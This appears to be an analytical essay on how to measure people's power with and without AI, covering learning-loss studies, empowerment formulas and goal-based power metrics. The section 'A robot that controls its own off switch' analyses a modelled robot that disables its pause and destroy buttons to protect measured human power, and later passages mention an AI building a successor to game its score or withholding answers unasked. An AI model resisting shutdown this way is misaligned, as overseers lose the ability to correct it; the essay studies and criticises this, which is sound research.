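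Lab experiments may also overstate the benefits of AI. Students in the trial had 35 minutes and little else to do, so they used the time that AI saved on drafting to read. At home, they can use it to finish early. Contractor and Reyes report a field study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework marks but lowered exam marks. The losses were mostly among students who finished their homework unusually fast and did unusually well in it. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study of millions of interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, in which many students seemed to be finishing assignments faster and learning less from them. Because that study did not assign AI at random, other changes since 2022 may partly explain the result.

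### Minutes, weeks and years

Over a year, the traveller forgot a third of what they could do alone. None of these trials lasted nearly that long. Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, and Bastani and colleagues tested them in the same lesson. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before testing. Budzyń and colleagues covered three months but had no control group.

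Small losses could add up over years, as Liu and colleagues fear. A pupil who misses a little practice in every lesson may never get far enough to learn algebra. But the losses could also be easy to reverse. Someone who copied eleven answers has missed practice on eleven problems, and half an hour of unaided work might make up for it. A trial could settle this by giving the AI group the practice they missed and then testing them again. The result would help show how worrying a six-point gap is.

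However, a short trial is enough to show that aided scores are poor evidence of unaided ability. During practice, pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as pupils with only a textbook, but the two groups did equally well in the unaided exam. The aided Othello scores were even more misleading, because they ranked many of the weaker players above stronger ones.

An assessor seems to learn more from how people use AI. In several of these studies, people who asked for explanations, took hints or set out their own reasoning did better without AI than people who asked for answers. Only Bastani and colleagues assigned different kinds of help at random, and even they changed two things at once, so the pattern may not be causal. It could still be useful to an examiner, because the chat log will be full of requests for answers whether copying made the candidate weak or the candidate copied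 because they were weak. An examiner who can't test people without AI could ask for the log along with the essay, though this may stop working once candidates know that someone reads it.

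## Measures of human power that include or exclude the AI

An examiner who wants an unaided score can take the AI away and retest the candidate. An AI that calculates a person's power in order to raise it can't run that test before every action, so its designers have to build the baseline into a formula by choosing what to assume the AI will do.

### Where the AI enters the formula

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recounts. For a person whose action A leads to a later state S′, it is

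E = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the *mutual information* between the action and the later state, the number of bits an observer would learn about the state from being told the action. It depends on how often the person takes each action, so the formula uses the highest value that any mix of actions could give. Engineers call this value the *capacity* of a channel, which here runs from the person's actions to the world. The formula uses the best mix only to calculate the score, and *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, points out that even an agent that seeks empowerment does not follow that mix when it acts.

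*Effective empowerment* uses the mix of actions the person is likely to take, rather than the mix that gives the highest value. A traveller who could get any of eight dishes but always orders lamb has 3 bits of empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment, because the action never varies.

Neither formula mentions an AI, but an AI changes the channel. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write the channel as

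P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(r | s) × P(s′ | s, a, r)

Here s is the present state, a is the person's action, and the sum runs over the AI's possible actions r. The AI's *policy*, π, gives the probability that it takes each action. The left side is the probability of reaching state s′ after the person does a, averaged over the AI's possible actions. The measure is AI-inclusive if π is the AI's real policy and AI-removed if π is a policy of doing nothing.

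Suppose the traveller is choosing between fish and lamb, and any misunderstanding brings the other dish. The traveller gets the right dish 80% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the app.

| What the formula assumes the app does | Right dish | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Translates as it really does | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Nothing | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Names a dish at random | 50% | 0 bits |

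The random app scores lower than no app because it interferes with a traveller who could have managed alone. A random assistant is therefore a different baseline from no assistant.

### Assistants that try to raise empowerment

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess what the person wants. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe how Du and colleagues tried this in 2020 with a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the end states vary when actions are random. In 2024, Myers and colleagues used effective empowerment, which they estimated by contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell things that belong together from things that don't.

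Such work mostly took place in simple grids and game-like settings. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help programmers. They reasoned that a programmer typing routine code has little empowerment because what comes next is predictable, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

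To train it, they took code that people had written and used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, for example, it would suggest three pieces of code with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 85%, because their combined probability is 73%. If the next piece had a probability of 40%, the combined probability would fall to 29%, so the assistant would leave that piece to the programmer.

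In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In simulations where a language model played the programmer, the success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher than with a more conventionally trained assistant.

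The objective rewards getting the programmer to the next decision quickly. It gives no weight to whether the programmer could still write the routine parts alone. This omission may matter less than it would with an assistant that wrote everything, because the programmer keeps practising making decisions. But the study compared two assistants, so it can't show what happens to programmers when neither is available.

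### Comparing power with a reference assistant

Yang and colleagues turn their comparison with a reference assistant into a formula for the power that a bystander loses to somebody else's assistant:

disempowerment = J(reference) − J(trained)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over a whole run, with later moments counting slightly less.

The runs take place on grids of 25 squares, where a user and a bystander walk towards changing goals while the assistant moves boxes. The reference assistant acts at random. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four types of trained assistant. Two types could freeze the bystander for three steps. The one that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts, the lowest share of the four, and the one that guessed the user's goal and pursued it did so in 96%, the highest.

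Counting the squares the bystander can reach would miss some of these losses, because the door may still count as reachable even if the bystander can get there only when someone else happens to clear the boxes away.

The choice of reference matters most when the layout starts with a box trapping the bystander in a corner. The trained assistant learns to leave the box alone because the user never needs that corner. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. The bystander has less power than under the reference, a random assistant, which might have moved the box by accident. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box there would not count as a loss.

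Their definition of empowerment uses the assistant's actual policy, but their method of estimating it does not. The program tries each of the bystander's possible first moves, has every other agent move at random, and records where the bystander is after three steps. It therefore estimates the power the bystander would have if the assistant started acting at random now. The assistant's past actions still affect the estimate, because the boxes stay where it put them. But if an assistant is ready to block every move the bystander makes, the score will not fall until the assistant starts blocking.

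### Counting the goals a person could attain

Empowerment counts any influence a person has, even if it is useless to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can give a person either a board of seven switches or the ability to attain any one of four goals for certain. The switches serve none of the person's goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, so they have eight options, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in total. The ability to attain a goal comes to only 3.7 bits, even when the formula also counts the choice of when to attain it. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore offer the switches. This would be like giving the traveller an app with seven display settings and no translations instead of one that translates.

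Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by starting from goals. They represent a goal as a set of states of the world, and define C as how capable a person is of attaining it. C is 1 if the person has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is

C(s) = γ × average of C(s′)

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant success count for less. The average covers what the person would do if they had this goal, what other people would do, and what the robot would do under its actual policy, which is what makes the measure AI-inclusive. (They call the AI a robot.) A person's power is

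I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum covers every goal the person might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2, so that reliable options count for more. Being certain of getting whichever of two dishes one orders is then worth log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Having an even chance of getting whichever of four dishes one orders is worth log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.

For the traveller's year with the translation app, suppose there are eight goals that each depend on one conversation, and ignore the discount γ.

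| | Chance of attaining each goal | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, AI-inclusive | 90% | 2.70 bits |
| At the start, AI-removed | 60% | 1.53 bits |
| A year later, AI-inclusive | 95% | 2.85 bits |
| A year later, AI-removed | 40% | 0.36 bits |

The two measures again disagree about the year: AI-inclusive power rose by 0.16 bits, while AI-removed power fell by 1.17.

Heitzig and Potham's earlier version of the measure assumes that a person plans for the worst thing the robot has not promised to avoid, but it calculates the score from what the robot would really do. Suppose the app would translate a complaint to the landlord faithfully but has never committed to doing so. The modelled traveller fears a garbled version and may not complain, so the goal counts as harder to attain. The app can then raise the traveller's power by making a binding promise. Heitzig and Potham say they assumed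 worst-case planning for the incentive it creates rather than for realism. The assumption also captures part of what is wrong with favour-dependence, because people find it hard to plan around help that nobody has promised.

### A robot that controls its own off switch

Heitzig and Potham combine power across people and moments by turning it into a penalty. Two settings, ξ and η, determine how strongly the measure protects the least powerful people and the moments when people have the least power. With one person and both settings at 1, each moment adds a penalty of 2^(−I), and the robot tries to keep the total low. The penalty is 1 at 0 bits of power, a half at 1 bit and a quarter at 2 bits. A person's first bit therefore reduces the penalty as much as all further bits combined could.

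They then ask whether such a robot would let people turn it off. In their model, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. The person has 100 bits of power while the robot is helping and 90 when it isn't. An enabled pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can also choose whether the robot runs. The robot assumes that whenever the person can press pause, they will do so with probability p.

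In their simulation, the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if p is below about 1/11. It usually disables the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose the robot's help.

The threshold of 1/11 depends on the appendix containing the model, which uses a penalty of 1/I instead of 2^(−I), apparently by mistake. With this penalty and both settings at 1, the penalty at each step is 1/100 if the button is disabled. If the button is enabled, the penalty is 1/101 when the robot is running and 1/91 when it is paused. Enabling the button is therefore better if p is below about 1/11.

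Under the main formula, the penalty is 2^(−100) with the button disabled, 2^(−101) with it enabled and the robot running, and 2^(−91) during a pause. In units of 2^(−101), these are 2, 1 and 1,024. Enabling the button is better only if (1 − p) + 1,024p < 2, which requires p to be below about 1 in 1,000. Apart from a small correction for discounting, the threshold for a gap of *d* bits between assisted and unassisted power is 1/(2^d − 1). The robot would therefore be much less willing to accept a pause than the simulation suggests.

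The robot protects itself because the measure counts its help as part of human power, so losing the robot counts as a loss to the person. It has no built-in goal of surviving. Heitzig and Potham say the robot may occasionally refuse to let people pause or destroy it, but they don't treat this as clearly bad. They point out that the robot refuses only when doing so increases human power, as they measure it.

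That defence is partly right, since people don't want a ventilator that anyone in the ward can switch off. But in the model, pausing never protects anyone, because the robot never malfunctions or misjudges what people need. A real person is most likely to press pause when something seems wrong, so a robot that treats p as a fixed habit will disable the button for the people who have a reason to use it.

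The robot's reason to resist also grows as people come to depend on it. At the start of the traveller's year, the gap between the two measures is 1.17 bits, and by the formula above the app would leave its pause button enabled if p is below 80%. By the end, the gap is 2.50 bits and the threshold is about 22%. Most of the change comes from the traveller's forgetting.

### Assuming that the robot will fail

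Heitzig and Potham suggest a remedy in another appendix. The robot's model of the world should include a chance at every step that the robot becomes *defunct* and does nothing, either permanently or until it recovers. A policy that left people helpless without the robot would then score badly, because the robot would expect to be defunct for part of the future. Heitzig and Potham also suggest including a chance that the robot becomes *corrupted* and starts working to reduce human power. This would probably give the pause button the protective value it lacks in their model, though they don't rerun the model to check.

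They want the chance of becoming defunct to be greater than 1 − γᵣ, where γᵣ is the robot's discount factor. If γᵣ is 0.99, the robot gives each step 1% less weight than the one before, and the chance of failure must be more than 1% per step. If failure is permanent and has a 1% chance per step, about half of the total weight falls on the time after the robot has failed, so the robot has to give life without it roughly as much weight as life with it. This assumption is much more pessimistic than the record of commercial AI services, which are down for about 1% of the time or less and then come back.

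Consider two ways of designing the translation app. Policy A teaches as it translates, and gives the traveller 3 bits of power when the app works and 1 bit when it doesn't, so eight dishes with the app and two without. Policy B puts everything into translation and gives 4 bits and 0 bits, so sixteen dishes with the app and whatever the waiter brings without it. Suppose each meal is a separate choice and the traveller knows beforehand whether the app is working. If *u* is the share of meals when it is down, the average power is

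A: 3(1 − u) + u = 3 − 2u

B: 4(1 − u) = 4 − 4u

A is better when u is more than a half. The average penalty, by contrast, is

A: (1 − u)/8 + u/2

B: (1 − u)/16 + u

A now has the lower penalty when u is more than one ninth, because losing the last bit adds a very large penalty.

| Share of meals without the app | Average bits, A and B | Average penalty, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 and **3.96** | 0.129 and **0.072** |
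| 20% | 2.60 and **3.20** | **0.200** and 0.250 |
| 60% | **1.80** and 1.60 | **0.350** and 0.625 |

Bold marks the better policy. In the first row, where the failure rate is closest to that of real AI services, the app that teaches nothing scores higher even on the measure that penalises low power. A stronger penalty lowers the threshold for favouring A to 1/65 if the product of ξ and η is 2, and to 1/513 if it is 3. Only the second is low enough to favour A when the app is down 1% of the time. Whether the robot teaches people therefore depends heavily on ξ and η, which its designers choose on ethical grounds.

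The result also depends on the traveller knowing whether the app is working. If the traveller has to order before finding out, the failures enter C itself as less reliable goals. With ζ at 2, A then gives log₂(2 + 6(1 − u)²) bits and B gives log₂(1 + 15(1 − u)²), so A is better only when u exceeds two thirds. The averse penalty makes no difference here, because there is only one kind of moment to score and the penalty ranks the two policies in the same order as the bits do. A robot will therefore tolerate more dependence if its designer includes failures in each goal's probability than if the designer treats an outage as a separate state. The separate state is usually more realistic, since people tend to notice when an AI stops answering.

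Measuring the expected capability of a person whose tool can fail also requires deciding how much weight to give failures. The hedge does this by exaggerating how often the robot fails, which is crude but easy to add to an existing system. Estimating when failures happen and how much harm they do, as with the weight w, would be more accurate, but a robot that made those estimates itself could err in its own favour.

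### Scoring people as if the AI were gone

A designer could avoid these problems by using only an AI-removed measure. The AI would then get credit only for what remains after it stops helping. Teaching the traveller twenty phrases would count, and so would helping with a job application that led to a salary. Interpreting at a hospital would count only if it had a lasting benefit, such as better health, and interpreting a chat with a neighbour might count for nothing.

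*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, rewards something similar in its section on learning. A simulated user asks for guidance without the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps without revealing it. But an AI that pursued only people's unaided power would have reason to withhold answers even from people who hadn't asked it to, such as a traveller in a hurry with no wish to learn.

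Such an AI would have less reason to resist a pause, because the help it gives while running doesn't count. It might still resist destruction, since it couldn't teach anyone afterwards. It could also cheat by building a second AI and leaving it with the traveller as a "resource", so the list of things to remove has to include any AI that the first one builds or starts.

More seriously, AI-removed measures can miss harm the AI is currently doing. Suppose a robot is holding a door shut. A measure that calculates people's power as though the robot were inactive would count them as able to walk out, so it would show no loss while the robot stands there. An AI-inclusive measure would show the loss at once. AI-removed measures are therefore a poor safeguard against an AI that interferes with people, even though they are good at detecting dependence.

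The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a test called *non-obstruction* that compares the two situations directly. An AI passes if, for every goal g in some broad set,

V(g, AI on) ≥ V(g, AI off)

V measures how well a person would achieve a given goal if they had it and pursued it as they actually would. An app that orders fish whatever the traveller says is fine for travellers who want fish, but it fails the test if they could have ordered lamb without it. The robot at the door also fails the test for anyone who might want to leave.

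Non-obstruction tests each goal separately, so large gains on some goals can't make up for a loss on another. Heitzig and Potham's measure combines the goals into one total, so an AI can score well by making ten things easier and one impossible. But non-obstruction doesn't reward helping. An AI that does nothing passes, so the test can set a minimum standard for an AI but can't be its whole objective.

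In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyse non-obstruction and *shutdown instructability*, a requirement based on the AI following a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. They show that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and that, under it, people keep their autonomy and avoid harm. A designer worried about the button model could impose such a requirement directly, instead of hoping that a measure of power will lead the robot to accept being turned off.

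### Which "off" world?

"AI off" can mean that nobody ever built the AI, or that someone switches it off today, after people have adapted to it. After a year, the traveller scores 60 under the first meaning and 40 under the second, even ignoring any changes in how town halls treat foreigners.

An objective that measures human power without the AI has to measure what people could do if the AI were switched off at each future moment. That score falls whenever the AI's users forget a skill. An AI told to raise the score for what people could do if nobody had built it would have no way to do so, because its behavior can't affect that score.

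Non-obstruction needs the first meaning, or at least a comparison that starts before anyone has adapted. Turner presents it as a question for people deciding whether to activate an AI. If they instead repeat the test every year, comparing leaving the AI on with switching it off that day, the test will become easier for the AI to pass as its users become more dependent. Suppose the company cuts costs, and the traveller now handles only 50% of conversations with the app.

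| | AI never built | AI switched off today |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided score after a year | 60, whatever the AI does | 40, because the traveller has forgotten some of the language |
| Non-obstruction, with an aided score of 50 | Fails, as 50 is less than 60 | Passes, as 50 is more than 40 |

The period the test covers also matters. Turner suggests about a year. If an app works well for two years and the company then withdraws it, a one-year test would not detect the harm, even with the right "off" world.

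The methods already described differ in which kind of "off" world they use, if any. In the button model, the person has 90 bits if the robot pauses now, so that figure would fall as the person's skills faded. Yang and colleagues use a version of each kind. They compare complete runs with runs in which a reference assistant was there from the start, but they score each moment within a run as if the assistant began acting at random from then on. Because their simulated people never lose skills, the two versions differ only in things like where the boxes are. Sharma and colleagues judge conversations in which the AI is working, so they need no "off" world.

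The right comparison for a decision is usually the world that the decision could bring about. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new AI should compare having it with never having it. An operator deciding whether to switch off an existing AI has to consider people as they are now, including what they have forgotten. Their forgetting may be a good reason to give them six months' notice and language lessons, but it does not show that the AI has benefited them.

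The two worlds also require different evidence. Studying the switch-off requires a trial outage, while studying the world without the AI requires a control group, though even the people in that group live among others who use it.
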